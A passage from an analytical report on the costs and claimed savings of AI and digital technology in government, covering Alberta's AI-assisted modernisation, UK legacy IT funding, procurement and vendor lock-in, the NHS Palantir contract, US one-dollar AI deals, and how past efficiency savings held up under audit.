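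Even with these doubts, the saving is probably large. If the final cost were five times the forecast, it would still be 76% below the bid.

AI clearly helped recover the rules. Staff had recorded more than 50 hours of video of themselves using the old systems, and the team used Google's Gemini model to turn it into detailed specifications within minutes. Glubish said consultants would have taken months. But the project leader, Cohen McLeod, said that in the rest of the work the team would move faster than expected and then reach a task it had to do by hand.

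The technology ministry has applied similar tools to the rest of the government's software. Around 50 AI agents scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours, according to Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), a case study by the supplier. Officials estimated that the work would otherwise take about 6.5 years. A rules engine flagged known patterns, and Claude then reviewed the matches. Where a program had no tests, Claude wrote them before changing it. The team rebuilt some systems in four or five days, including a subsidy portal that had originally taken five months. Engineers approved every repair before release.

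The province-wide savings are much less certain. Officials told Hemmadi that modernising everything would normally cost about $2 billion and take a century, and that AI could do it in four years for 5% of the cost. Janak Alford, the ministry's top official, explained the long timeline in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*. At the rate the ministry was modernising when he arrived, getting through every system once would have taken about 130 years. That figure reflects how little the government was replacing, not how long the work needs to take. Any government could shorten it by spending more, with or without AI.

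Alford described the 95% reduction as a goal. A provincial news release, reproduced in AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, also described it as a potential time saving of "as much as" 95%. In July 2026, one ministry was still planning to replace 185 old systems with 16 new ones. The government had built more than 1,000 applications with AI, but Alford said the vast majority were prototypes.

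He also said the government was saving $2 million a week, or about $104 million a year. But the technology ministry's budget rose by $93 million to $1.1 billion, according to Alberta Hansard's *Standing Committee on Alberta’s Economic Future* (2026), the record of a March budget hearing. The ministry has other responsibilities, and the savings may appear in other ministries' budgets. Some of the $2 million, though, is probably avoided spending on suppliers. Like avoided hiring, this frees cash only if the money was already in the budget.

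Glubish told Public Digital that the infrastructure project "might look like an overnight success story, but it took seven years". Public Digital argues that political support, investment in the government's own staff and permission to experiment made the result possible. It is a consultancy that sells this kind of help, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The history partly supports the argument, since Alberta had experienced people who could take over when officials cancelled the procurement. But the seven years of groundwork may not have been enough without AI, since the province might otherwise have replaced the systems sooner. Alford said AI was doing nothing for his ministry 18 months earlier.

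Other governments can test the approach cheaply, because Alberta has published 21 technical papers and its tools free of charge, according to BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government*. They would find it harder to assemble a similar team. In Britain, around half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled in 2024, according to FutureScot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*.

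### Capital money and running costs

British departments have one budget for capital, which pays for assets such as buildings and newly built software, and another for day-to-day costs such as salaries, subscriptions and maintenance. The Treasury calls the second *resource* funding. Many officials told DSIT that capital was easier to get than resource funding, and only one in five people it surveyed thought the funding model allowed effective investment in digital services and in running them.

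This is one way governments create legacy systems. For example, a department gets £20 million of capital to build a new service, and the team breaks up when the service opens. Nobody has enough resource funding to update the software each year, so it gradually falls out of support. Eventually the department can make a case for another £20 million. The mismatch has become worse as suppliers have moved from selling equipment and software to renting them.

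In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended raising the resource-funded share of digital spending from 43–46% to 75% by the end of the Spending Review period. On a digital budget of £100 million, that would move about £30 million a year from building systems to running and improving them. The shift is sensible, but a percentage is a poor target by itself because a department could reach 75% by cancelling capital projects and repairing nothing. The committee also wanted departments to report how well their digital spending performed, which would make this easier to spot.

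The present rules could also discourage an Alberta-style project. A contract to build a system looks like a capital purchase, while a permanent team of programmers is mostly a salary cost, though accountants can treat some of its work as capital. DSIT found that limits on staff numbers had also made it easier to hire contractors than permanent staff, even though a contractor in central government costs three times as much a year on average.

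A review for New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2026) found that funding and approval processes suited large capital projects better than modern, fast-moving technology. It also found that the country's central digital agency had limited influence over decisions on funding, design and buying.

Extra money for legacy repairs doesn't help if departments spend it on something else, and a department under pressure may do so because an old system that survives another year attracts no attention. After the 2025 Spending Review, GDS and the Treasury ring-fenced important cyber and legacy funding and began work on a way to monitor it, according to PublicTechnology. By May 2026, the monitoring and the work on measuring what legacy systems cost had both been delayed until the autumn, Mian told the Public Accounts Committee in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent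 Secretary* (2026). The £20 billion that ministers cite for digital priorities across government covers much more than legacy repairs, so it doesn't show whether the highest-risk systems now have enough funding.

The think tank Re:State proposed that DSIT and departments should jointly invest in repairs, and that a taskforce inside GDS should deal with the riskiest systems across departments. Its report called old systems a "deadweight" on the public sector (Horton, 2026, *Public sector reform 'will stall' without legacy IT overhaul*). Joint funding makes sense where the benefits fall outside the department that pays. The Home Office runs the Police National Computer, for example, but every police force would gain from a better one.

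Before its abolition, DSIT had begun to prioritise replacing old technology. In May 2026 it closed some AI pilots for this reason, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. It also planned to renegotiate large technology contracts and reinvest the savings in the systems that keep services running.

In October the government accepted the case for stronger coordination of legacy repairs. It promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a dedicated taskforce, UK Parliament reported. Any repairs the taskforce leads will come after that plan. DSIT had separately promised a legacy action plan for 2026 containing the first targets for fixing old systems. Departments remain accountable for their own technology, and GDS now sits in the culture and digital department, which has no direct control over what the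 Home Office or the tax authority spends. Unless the taskforce has its own money, or the Treasury's backing to withhold money from departments, it will depend on departments agreeing with its priorities.

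## Buying AI for government

Governments buy most of their technology from outside suppliers, so the saving from AI depends partly on what those suppliers charge and how long a purchase takes. In 2023, about £21 billion of the UK public sector's £26 billion of digital spending went to third parties, including the 55% spent on contractors, managed services and consultants.

Contractors are the clearest case of overspending. DSIT put their average cost at £182,000 a year, against £61,000 for a permanent employee. The public sector has around 20,000 contractors in digital and data jobs, so replacing half of them with permanent staff at the average cost would save about £1.2 billion a year. That is slightly more than the £1.1 billion GDS expected AI to save across the civil service. Recruiting 10,000 people at public sector pay would be hard, but even if each cost £90,000 a year, the saving would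 still be over £900 million.

Public bodies also buy separately. Each of the NHS's 209 hospital and other secondary care organisations negotiates for its own infrastructure, and most of England's councils do the same. DSIT found that 12 departments bought Google products through seven resellers, so the departments missed volume discounts of 10%. A larger claimed saving from better buying, 12–44%, is for devices such as laptops and can't be used to estimate savings on AI.

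The final cost is also often higher than the contract price. In 2023 the public sector spent over 50% more with managed service providers than their contracts were worth, partly because departments changed what they wanted. For the hypothetical office with the £100,000 AI tool, a 50% overrun would turn a yearly gain of £23,750 into a loss of £26,250.

### From the need to the security check

Suppose the benefits office with the old mainframe wants to buy its AI tool for reading letters and drafting replies. It first has to define the need in terms that suppliers can respond to and the office can later check, such as "halve the time caseworkers spend on reading and drafting" rather than "an AI assistant". The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found that departments too often go to market with a poorly defined requirement. Talking to suppliers early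 would help, and the Procurement Act 2023 allows it, but digital specialists said commercial teams often advise against it as too risky.

Commercial teams also remove technical requirements to make a contract cheaper. Removing the interface to the mainframe would lower the price, but the office would lose the staff time, worth about £1 million a year, that the interface would save. The auditors say cuts like this have contributed to the decay of many old systems.

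Next, the office has to write a business case stating costs and benefits before it knows how well the tool works on its letters. Digital leaders told the auditors that there is an incentive to promise a high return and give a false impression of certainty. The officials who assess the bids may not be able to correct this, since the UK government's *Performance review of digital spend* found that Treasury spending teams need more technical support. The process can also cost more than the decision warrants. DSIT cites a £500,000 business case for renewing Microsoft licences and a £90 licence that had to go to an assurance board.

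The office then either runs its own competition or uses a *framework*, an agreement that lets public bodies buy from approved suppliers on set terms. Frameworks are usually quicker. Departments and other bodies bought £9 billion of digital goods and services through the Crown Commercial Service's frameworks in 2022–23. But a framework set up three years ago may not include a company founded last year. To buy from that company, the office would have to go through a reseller, which adds a margin, or run its own competition.

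Before the office uses the tool on real letters, it has to assess security and data protection. It needs to know where the supplier will process the letters, who can read them, how long the supplier keeps them and whether the supplier can use them to train its models. These are reasonable questions, but every department that buys the same product may ask them again. The office may also have to reopen the assessment after an update, for example if a tool that only drafted text can now search records.

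### From the pilot to the exit

A supplier's published test scores are a poor guide to how the tool will handle thirty years of notes and codes like 7K, so the office needs to test it on the office's own cases. This is unusual in procurement, because a buyer can judge most products from a specification. The office could take 400 closed cases, have experienced caseworkers agree on the right answers, and compare the tool's answers with theirs. If the tool gets 90% right, its true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. The office should keep these cases from the supplier so that they can be reused in later tests.

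The office will need to test the product again during the contract because the supplier may replace the underlying AI model several times in three years. The new model is usually better overall, but it could be worse at some task the office depends on. A sensible contract would allow changes so that the product doesn't become outdated, but would require the supplier to give notice of each change and time to rerun the test, and would let the office leave if the results fall below an agreed level.

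Usage-based pricing is the other difficulty in the contract. Many AI suppliers charge by the amount of text a model processes. Suppose a typical case costs 50p and the office handles 100,000 cases a year, for a total of £50,000. The office then upgrades to an agent that reads the whole claim history and checks its own work, and so processes eight times as much text. The annual bill rises to £400,000, almost half the value of the staff time the tool saves (£830,000), and the office has to cover the extra £350,000 from a budget fixed the year before. Falling prices may offset some of this increase. The office can ask for a spending cap or a fixed price per case, although the supplier will charge for taking on the risk.

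Scaling up a pilot may require a second purchase. The law lets departments buy small pilots without a full competition, but a rollout to thousands of staff usually costs more than the limit for such purchases. Unless the original competition covered the larger contract, the department has to write another business case and invite other suppliers to bid. The table compares two ways of scaling up, using invented durations.

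| Step | Small pilot first, then a competition | One competition for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the need | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| First business case | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| First purchase | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Security and data protection | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Pilot | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Second business case and competition | 30 weeks | None |
| Final contract | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
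| **Total** | **80 weeks** | **70 weeks** |

The small pilot gives the office results 20 weeks earlier, which is valuable if the tool proves useless. But if it works, staff wait 34 weeks after the pilot to get it back. By then the supplier may have changed the model, so the results may no longer apply to what the office is buying. With one competition, the wait is four weeks and the rollout starts ten weeks sooner, which is worth about £160,000 of staff time. For a tool that has already worked in a similar office, the single competition is probably better.

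Re:State's *The Scaling State*, published in October 2026, argues that many promising projects stay isolated because funding and procurement systems were designed before AI, and it proposes new approaches to both. Some real delays are longer than those in the table. The NHS chest-scan programme signed its contracts four to ten months late, and the NHS expects the next competition for its national data platform to take 18 months.

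The last step is leaving the supplier, and the office has to plan for it before signing the contract, while suppliers are still competing. It needs the right to take its data out in a usable form, along with the instructions, test cases and corrections that staff have built up. It also needs to know what the supplier will charge to help it leave.

### Who manages the suppliers

Five large digital programmes that the National Audit Office had examined, including Universal Credit and the replacement for the Police National Computer, together cost £3.3 billion more than forecast and ran a combined 29 years late. The auditors blamed this partly on how departments dealt with suppliers. The £3.3 billion is a rough figure because it includes £0.9 billion for Universal Credit, part of which is inflation, as the programme's two estimates use prices from different years. None of the five was mainly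 an AI purchase, but an AI tool that has to work with old systems could run into the same problems.

In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported that the government lacked the skills to manage digital purchases. It pointed out that only 15 of the 6,000 people in the Government Commercial Function, the civil service's network of buyers, were dedicated to managing technology suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC*. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 15 look after the 19 largest suppliers and the National Audit Office counted another 120 people with a digital focus in the Crown Commercial Service. But even 135 people is a small number for at least £14 billion of spending a year.

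The committee was also concerned that a new Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence would have only 24 experts and little authority over departments. It asked for better data on spending by the autumn, because the government had no central record. In September, ministers said detailed answers would have to wait until December (Dunton, 2025, *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*).

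By May 2026 the Cabinet Office and DSIT considered six of the recommendations complete. They reported in a letter, summarised in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), that over 5,000 commercial staff had finished at least one phase of digital training and that the government had written a new guide to dealing with digital suppliers. The committee replied in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that it was "not yet reassured". It said it could find no single plan showing which skills were missing, and no statement of how many digital experts the commercial function had or intended to have.

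The committee has the stronger case. Training 5,000 people is a real effort, but it doesn't show whether a department dealing with a cloud company has anyone on its negotiating team who understands the product. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of specialists in each department.

The government has also delayed completion of its most ambitious central purchase, a joint procurement of cloud services, from December 2025 to April 2027. The procurement could cover £10–40 billion of contracts over ten years. Combining demand should bring better prices, but departments that wait for the joint deal may have to extend existing contracts.

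### How lock-in uses up a saving

*Vendor lock-in* is dependence on a supplier that makes leaving costly or slow. A department may not notice it during the first contract, when the price is fixed. At renewal, the supplier can charge more than its rivals by almost as much as it would cost the department to switch:

*highest yearly price increase = cost of switching ÷ years in the new contract*

Suppose an AI tool costs £200,000 a year and lets an office cut its spending by £500,000 a year, a net saving of £300,000. A rival offers an equally good tool at the same price, but switching would cost £600,000 for moving the data, rebuilding the connections and retraining staff. For a three-year renewal, the current supplier can therefore raise its price by up to £200,000 a year before switching becomes cheaper. That increase would reduce the office's net saving to £100,000 a year. If the office had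 kept the switching cost to £150,000, the supplier could raise its price by only £50,000 a year.

Without a rival supplier, the limit is much higher, because the office has already cut the posts that the tool replaced and its alternative is to recruit and train people again. The supplier could take nearly all of the £500,000. A department that turns all of its saving into cash therefore has the weakest position at renewal, unless it has kept another supplier available.

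This already happens with ordinary software. After buying VMware, which makes software for running servers, Broadcom raised the software's price. DSIT found that the UK government was exposed to the increase because it had no cross-government agreement. English councils buy children's social care systems from three main suppliers and keep each system for a median of ten years. DSIT thinks those suppliers have little incentive to improve their products.

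Spreading work across several suppliers can cost more than it saves. The National Audit Office warned that running a service on several cloud platforms is more complex, needs scarcer skills and means giving up features that only one provider offers. For most departments it is cheaper to use one platform and keep the data, tests and interfaces in a form that another supplier could take over. AI models may be easier to swap than cloud platforms, because many tools just send text to a model and get text back. But once staff have built dozens of agents inside a supplier's product, moving those agents takes more work than changing the model.

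### The NHS Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by the American company Palantir to run the Federated Data Platform, which links data from hospitals and other NHS organisations. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. By June 2026, 168 hospital and other trusts had signed up, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament.

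The NHS had tried to avoid lock-in. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes an initial term of three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. The NHS can export its data at any time, and it owns the common data model and any components it commissions. Palantir can't use NHS data to train AI models or develop products, but it keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on. The NHS could therefore take its data and designs to another supplier, but would probably have to rebuild many of the applications staff use every day.

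In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to stop using Palantir at the first opportunity, in March 2027, and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The committee called dependence on Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness" and argued that other companies could do the work. Later that month Preet Kaur Gill, a health minister, told another committee that the NHS can't run procurement on political preference (McDonald, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*, 2026).

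A government review then concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would run until March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology". A competition for the next contract will begin in the second half of 2027. It will put more emphasis on open standards, and foreign companies will be able to bid. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again, and the company described the decision as "good news for patients and for the NHS".

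Campaigners rejected the four-month argument. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) wrote for the campaign group Foxglove that Palantir must keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If so, ending the contract in March 2027 would not have shut the platform down, because Palantir could have kept running it until March 2029, the same date as under the extension.

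Ending the contract would have committed the NHS to leaving Foundry and given trusts a reason to stop building on it. Extending the contract avoids a hurried move but gives trusts two more years to become dependent on the software. At the average rate implied by the maximum contract value, those two years would cost about £94 million. The support period might have cost less or more, and ministers have not published a comparison.

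By November 2026 the government had little choice but to keep Palantir for some time, whichever option it took. The contract had included the March 2027 break date since 2023. An 18-month competition would have had to start by September 2025 to finish before the break, and earlier still to leave time for moving 168 trusts. A break clause gives a buyer bargaining power only if another supplier is ready or could be in time.

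The next deadline looks tight too. A competition that starts between July and December 2027 and takes 18 months will end between January and June 2029. At best, the new supplier would have about three months to take over before the contract ends. At worst, no supplier would have been chosen by then. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), a campaign group's account of the announcement, gives January 2027 as the start of the transition, so some preparation can happen before the competition starts. Even so, the NHS may well need one of the contract's two one-year extension options.

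### Building instead of buying

A government can avoid some of these problems by writing its own software. The British government's Incubator for AI wrote several tools, including Redbox, an assistant that let civil servants ask questions about documents and summarise them. By April 2026 the government had paused pilots of in-house tools because widely available products had superseded them.

The cost of a small team was probably not the reason. Eight permanent staff at DSIT's average cost come to £490,000 a year, which would buy about 2,000 licences for a commercial assistant at the £20 per person per month assumed earlier. Eight contractors would cost as much as about 6,000 licences. Paying a model supplier for usage would add to both totals, but a tool for tens of thousands of civil servants could still be cheaper to build than to buy.

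Microsoft and its competitors constantly improve their assistants and put them inside programs that staff already use. A team of eight can copy the main features of such a product once, but it can't repeat the work every few months to keep up. The National Audit Office had already criticised the government's habit of building bespoke products for needs it wrongly thinks are unique.

The pilots may still have been worth the money, though that is hard to judge without published costs. They let officials try AI before suitable products were on sale, and people who have built an assistant are harder to mislead about what one should cost.

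A reasonable rule is to buy software that every large organisation needs and build software for work that only government does. No company sells a tool that can explain why a claim moved to status 7K in 2011, and the office might be the only customer for one. Alberta's property system also had few users and rules that its own staff knew best. Most in-house AI tools still depend on a commercial model, but a team that controls the rest of the software can replace the model more easily.

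In March 2025 the government's chief technology officer, David Knott, promised a sourcing strategy on when departments should build and when they should buy. AI makes such a strategy harder to write, because coding tools reduce the cost of building while suppliers keep adding features to their products. Because both options keep changing, a decision made in 2024 may need to be reviewed in 2026.

### One-dollar AI in the United States

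The US government has gone further in buying AI centrally. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, negotiates directly with technology companies on behalf of the whole government under its OneGov programme. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Anthropic matched the price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency until the end of 2026. The following month xAI offered Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

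Because these deals cost an agency only a dollar, it doesn't need a competition or much of a business case, and it can try several products on its own work before choosing one. If suppliers then compete properly for the paid contracts, the trial will have cost taxpayers very little.

The objection is that suppliers offer such prices because they expect to recover the money later. Under the terms OpenAI announced, its introductory year ended in August 2026. An agency with 50,000 staff that then paid $20 per person per month would spend $12 million a year. By then its staff would be used to the product and might have built their own tools with it. A smaller company that can't afford to give its software away may never get a trial. The low price also distorts estimates of savings, because an agency that subtracts only the $1 price from its first-year benefits will report a net saving that it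 can't repeat.

Security approval used to be one of the slowest steps. A cloud service needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that lets agencies reuse one another's security assessments, and this often took a year or more. In 2025 the government introduced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks, and gave priority to AI assistants. Faster approval should bring in more suppliers, which would help keep prices down. But the approval covers only the general security of the service, so an agency still has to decide whether to use the service with tax records or medical files.

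An agency could keep most of the benefit of a one-dollar offer by agreeing on the renewal price, or at least a maximum, before it gives the tool to staff. It has more bargaining power then than it will a year later.

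## Checking whether the savings arrived

A year after buying an AI tool, a department has a business case that predicted a saving and a budget that may or may not have changed. Linking the two is difficult unless somebody prepared for the check before the tool arrived. Britain's official guide to estimating digital benefits, from the Government Digital Service, covers only how to make the economic case for a project and gives no advice on tracking the benefits afterwards.

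### The audit, step by step

1. Before launch, record how many cases the office handles, how long they take, what they cost and how many go wrong. This baseline should cover a full year if the work is seasonal.
2. Name the budget that will fall, or the output that will rise, and the manager who will answer for it.
3. Choose a comparison, such as similar offices that will get the tool later. Some of the change would have happened anyway.
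4. Deduct all the costs, including any that fall on another department.
5. Check the quality of the service through waiting times, complaints, appeals and reopened cases.
6. List the other projects that claim savings from the same staff or cases, and count each gain only once.
7. Measure again after a year or more, when introductory prices have ended and the first enthusiasm has worn off.

Suppose the benefits office reports that its AI tool has saved 20 minutes on each of its 100,000 cases a year, worth £833,000. An audit could reduce that as follows, with invented deductions:

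| Check | Minutes saved per case | Value a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving the office reported | 20 | £833,000 |
| Similar offices without the tool also became 3 minutes faster | 17 | £708,000 |
| Reopened cases take back 2 minutes | 15 | £625,000 |
| The project for a new online form has already claimed 3 minutes | 12 | £500,000 |
| Licences, support and training cost £200,000 | | £300,000 |

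The tool is still worth having, but its net benefit is 36% of the reported saving. If the office's staffing budget has fallen by £350,000, the cash saving after costs is £150,000. The other £150,000 of the net benefit is staff time the office can use for something else.

### The Gershon programme and its successor

In 2004 the UK government accepted a review of public sector efficiency by Sir Peter Gershon and set departments a target of £21.5 billion a year in gains by March 2008. By September 2006 departments had reported £13.3 billion. The National Audit Office tested the five largest projects and 20 others chosen at random for *The Efficiency Programme* (2007), then extrapolated the results to the whole amount. Its *Progress with VFM savings and lessons for cost reduction programmes* (2010) covers the successor programme, which ran from 2008 to 2011. For that report, auditors tested £2.8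 billion of savings from five departments.

| Programme | Amount assessed | Sound | Uncertain | Doubtful or overstated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gershon, 2004–08 | £13.3 billion | £3.5 billion (26%) | £6.7 billion (51%) | £3.1 billion (23%) |
| Successor, 2008–11 | £2.8 billion | £1.1 billion (38%) | £1.2 billion (44%) | £0.5 billion (18%) |

The auditors could fully support only between a quarter and two fifths of the claimed savings. Many of the uncertain savings were probably real, and according to the 2007 report, poor measurement could also have hidden some gains. The government later announced that the Gershon programme had saved £26.5 billion, beating its target, but the auditors' results cover only the first half of that sum.

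Baselines caused some of the largest errors. The Department of Health reported saving £518 million from shorter hospital stays, after adjusting the baseline year because the figures were volatile. Without the adjustment, the saving was £209 million. In the successor programme, the Department for Transport measured £307 million of rail savings against an estimate of earlier spending that turned out to be too high. This mistake accounts for 60% of the savings the auditors rated as doubtful.

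Gershon's rules also let departments report savings without deducting costs. The Department for Work and Pensions reported nearly £300 million in savings from paying benefits electronically. It also paid about £164 million in 2005–06 for Post Office accounts, through which some claimants received these payments, but that cost belonged to a different programme. Deducting it would have removed more than half the saving.

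The claimed saving most like an AI estimate was £93 million from relieving family doctors of bureaucratic tasks, such as signing passport forms. For most of these tasks, the Department of Health assumed that the changes would take effect half the time on average. It never checked this assumption, because a follow-up would have burdened doctors and the sum was small by the department's standards. Many AI estimates contain a similar guess about how many staff will use the tool.

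Some departments also couldn't show that they had maintained the quality of their services. While the Department for Work and Pensions was cutting posts, the average time to process a claim for unemployment benefit rose from 11 days in March 2004 to 16 in March 2006. Staff blamed the reforms that made the cuts possible, though the auditors didn't establish the cause. At the Home Office, the auditors rejected £58 million of savings that were not new or were already counted elsewhere.

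Claims about staff numbers were the most reliable, since auditors could compare them with the payroll, but even these needed care. Departments reported 45,551 fewer posts, while official statistics showed the civil service shrinking by only 12,000. Much of the difference was legitimate, because about 12,000 magistrates' court staff had moved into the civil service from local government. Departments had also left out about 2,300 new posts and counted some cuts from before the programme began.

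Measurement improved with practice. The National Audit Office's *Progress in improving government efficiency*, its first review of the Gershon programme, warned that the £4.7 billion reported by then was not final. At the end of 2005, 108 projects still had no baseline, but a year later they all did. The share of sound savings rose even under the successor programme's stricter rules, which required savings to release cash, last at least three years and be net of costs. Time savings that didn't reduce the number of posts no longer counted, so the 26 minutes a day from the Copilot trial would not have qualified.

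### What the Government Digital Service saved in the 2010s

The original GDS is a closer precedent for AI because it promised savings from better technology. In 2012 the government's digital strategy claimed that departments could save up to £1.7 billion a year by moving transactions online. The National Audit Office later found "little evidence" that departments were making the expected savings, according to Computer Weekly.

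GDS chose 25 services to redesign as examples. When it reviewed them in 2015, it had financial data for 22, and only 12 of these had a positive net present value, meaning their benefits exceeded their costs after discounting for time. The National Audit Office reported in *Digital transformation in government* (2017) that in nearly two-thirds of the redesigned services, the online improvements had not made the existing systems behind them more efficient, so legacy systems were already limiting savings a decade before departments tried to connect AI to them.

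GDS also claimed savings from controlling other departments' spending. Departments needed its approval for digital projects above £100,000 and for some larger IT investments. If a department asked for £10 million and GDS approved a smaller version for £7 million, GDS counted £3 million as saved. The reported saving would still be £3 million even if the department went on to spend £9 million. This method also rewards departments for asking for too much.

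The National Audit Office found that GDS had often ignored its own method in the 2013–14 figures and left out some costs, such as software support for the option a department had chosen. GDS corrected the errors and reduced its claim to £91 million. Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reports that the auditors couldn't supply the original figure, so we can't calculate what share of the claim remained. The auditors had also rejected almost half of the Cabinet Office's savings claims for 2011–12, according to The Register's *NAO slaps down Cabinet Office gov-IT savings claims AGAIN* (2014).

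The corrected figures were more careful but had the same weakness. GDS reported savings of £339 million from spending controls in 2015–16. The government's internal auditors pointed out that this was the difference between original and revised plans, not between plans and actual spending (BusinessCloud, *GDS saves taxpayer 339m pounds*, 2017). GDS reported that its controls had cut IT spending by a total of £1.3 billion over five years. Some of that was surely real, since stopping a bad project saves money, but nobody can tell how much by comparing plans.

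An old baseline can make savings look newer than they are. The Cabinet Office reported £14.3 billion of savings across government in 2013–14, of which about £200 million was digital. The total for 2014–15 was £18.6 billion, measured largely against spending in 2009–10, according to the Cabinet Office's *Savings validation 2015-16 Summary report* (2017). A contract renegotiated in 2011 could still count towards such a total four years later. Using the older baseline is a fair way to show how much less the government spends than it used to, but a reader could easily mistake the whole sum for new savings.

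The American government has tried to make checks like these a legal duty. In 2012 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to review all their IT every year, remove duplication and report what they saved. Congress strengthened the requirement in 2014. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) reports that a decade later, agencies and the budget office were still not carrying out the reviews in full. Of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made on federal IT since 2010, 463 remained open. These findings suggest that a law requiring agencies to look for savings isn't enough to make them count the results properly, but because they concern missing checks, they don't show what share of American savings claims would pass an audit.

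### How far the record applies to AI

The Gershon programme and its successor can serve as a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases that gives a starting estimate for a new one. If we crudely count sound savings in full, uncertain ones at half and doubtful ones at nothing, departments achieved 52% of the savings they reported under Gershon and 60% under its successor. At those rates, the £366 million of technology efficiencies that departments reported for 2025–26 would be worth about £190–220 million.

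That discount applies to savings that departments say they have already made. A forecast such as the £45 billion needs a larger discount, because some planned savings never happen. The National Audit Office suggested in 2010 that departments plan for more savings than they need, because on average about 20% of a year's planned savings are not made.

AI savings may also be harder to verify than those in the two programmes. The largest group of Gershon savings, £5.5 billion, came from buying things more cheaply, which an auditor can check by comparing invoices. Only £2.4 billion came from freeing front-line staff from unproductive work, which is closer to what AI does. But AI tools automatically record who uses them and when, and with records like these the auditors could have answered their question about the family doctors' paperwork. A department that sets up the comparison properly could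 know far more about its savings than any department did in 2006.

The results of past savings programmes are better evidence of how well departments measure savings than of how much AI could save. Civil servants in 2006 had no software that could read a letter and draft the reply, so AI could save more than those programmes did. But departments still have many of the same data problems and still have reasons to report a high figure.

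### Prescriptions, bereavements and phone calls

Savings from a single service should be easier to check, because there is only one process to measure. The NHS's Electronic Prescription Service sends prescriptions from a doctor's surgery to a pharmacy without paper. The official figure for its savings is £130 million between 2013 and 2016, or about £43 million a year. Much of the gain from such a system is staff time no longer spent printing, signing, sorting and collecting forms. Most surgeries and pharmacies are independent businesses that the NHS pays under contract, so they keep the benefit unless the NHS pays them less. An auditor would therefore want to know how much of the £130 million reached the NHS budget.

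Tell Us Once lets a bereaved person report a death to many public bodies at the same time. The government says it saves over £20 million a year. A service like this can save money because fewer officials have to handle the same news, and because departments can stop pensions and benefits sooner, before they make overpayments that would be hard to recover from the family. The second saving is cashable and leaves a record in the payment system, so an auditor could test it by comparing overpayments after deaths reported through the service with those after other deaths. Neither this figure nor the one for prescriptions appears to have been independently audited.

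These successful services have run for years without generative AI, and their savings are in the tens of millions. Saving £45 billion a year would take about a thousand services as productive as electronic prescriptions.

The AI examples are newer and less certain. One is the system that, according to GDS, cut a £500,000 annual cost at Citizens Advice Scotland by 94%. If that cost included the pay of advisers who moved to front-line work, the charity is still paying them, so much of the saving is a transfer between budgets and total spending hasn't fallen by the full £470,000. The public may well still be better off, because more advisers are available for difficult problems.

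At Derby City Council, an AI phone system handles 45% of incoming calls and can direct callers to more than 40 departments. That percentage doesn't measure the money saved, which depends on what the system does with each call. If it answers a question about bin collections, it saves staff the whole call, but if it passes the caller to the housing team, it saves only the time staff used to spend transferring the call. To estimate the saving, the council would need to count these two kinds of call separately and check how many people ring back.

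GDS presents both as case studies and doesn't mention an independent check of either. It also estimates that automating customer service could bring benefits of up to £1 billion a year, but two organisations that it picked as successes are weak support for a figure of that size. The same guidance cites a study in which customer support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries an hour. That effect is much smaller than the one in Scotland, but the two results are compatible because the agents in the study still answered every inquiry themselves.

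No national auditor appears to have confirmed a cash saving from generative AI in government in 2025 or 2026. This is partly because a department that introduced a tool in late 2025 and waited a full year to measure its effect would only now be ready for an audit. So far, the published figures come from the organisations said to have made the savings, their suppliers or the departments promoting the technology.

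### When errors cancel the saving

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why an audit can't stop at the first year's results. From 2015, the government used an automated system to look for benefit overpayments. The system compared benefit records with tax records, but benefits depended on fortnightly income and the tax records gave annual income. It often estimated fortnightly income by dividing the annual figure by 26.

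Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six months, when they earned nothing. The system would count their income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were out of work. It would then bill them for benefits they had been entitled to. People who couldn't find old payslips to prove the system wrong could end up paying.

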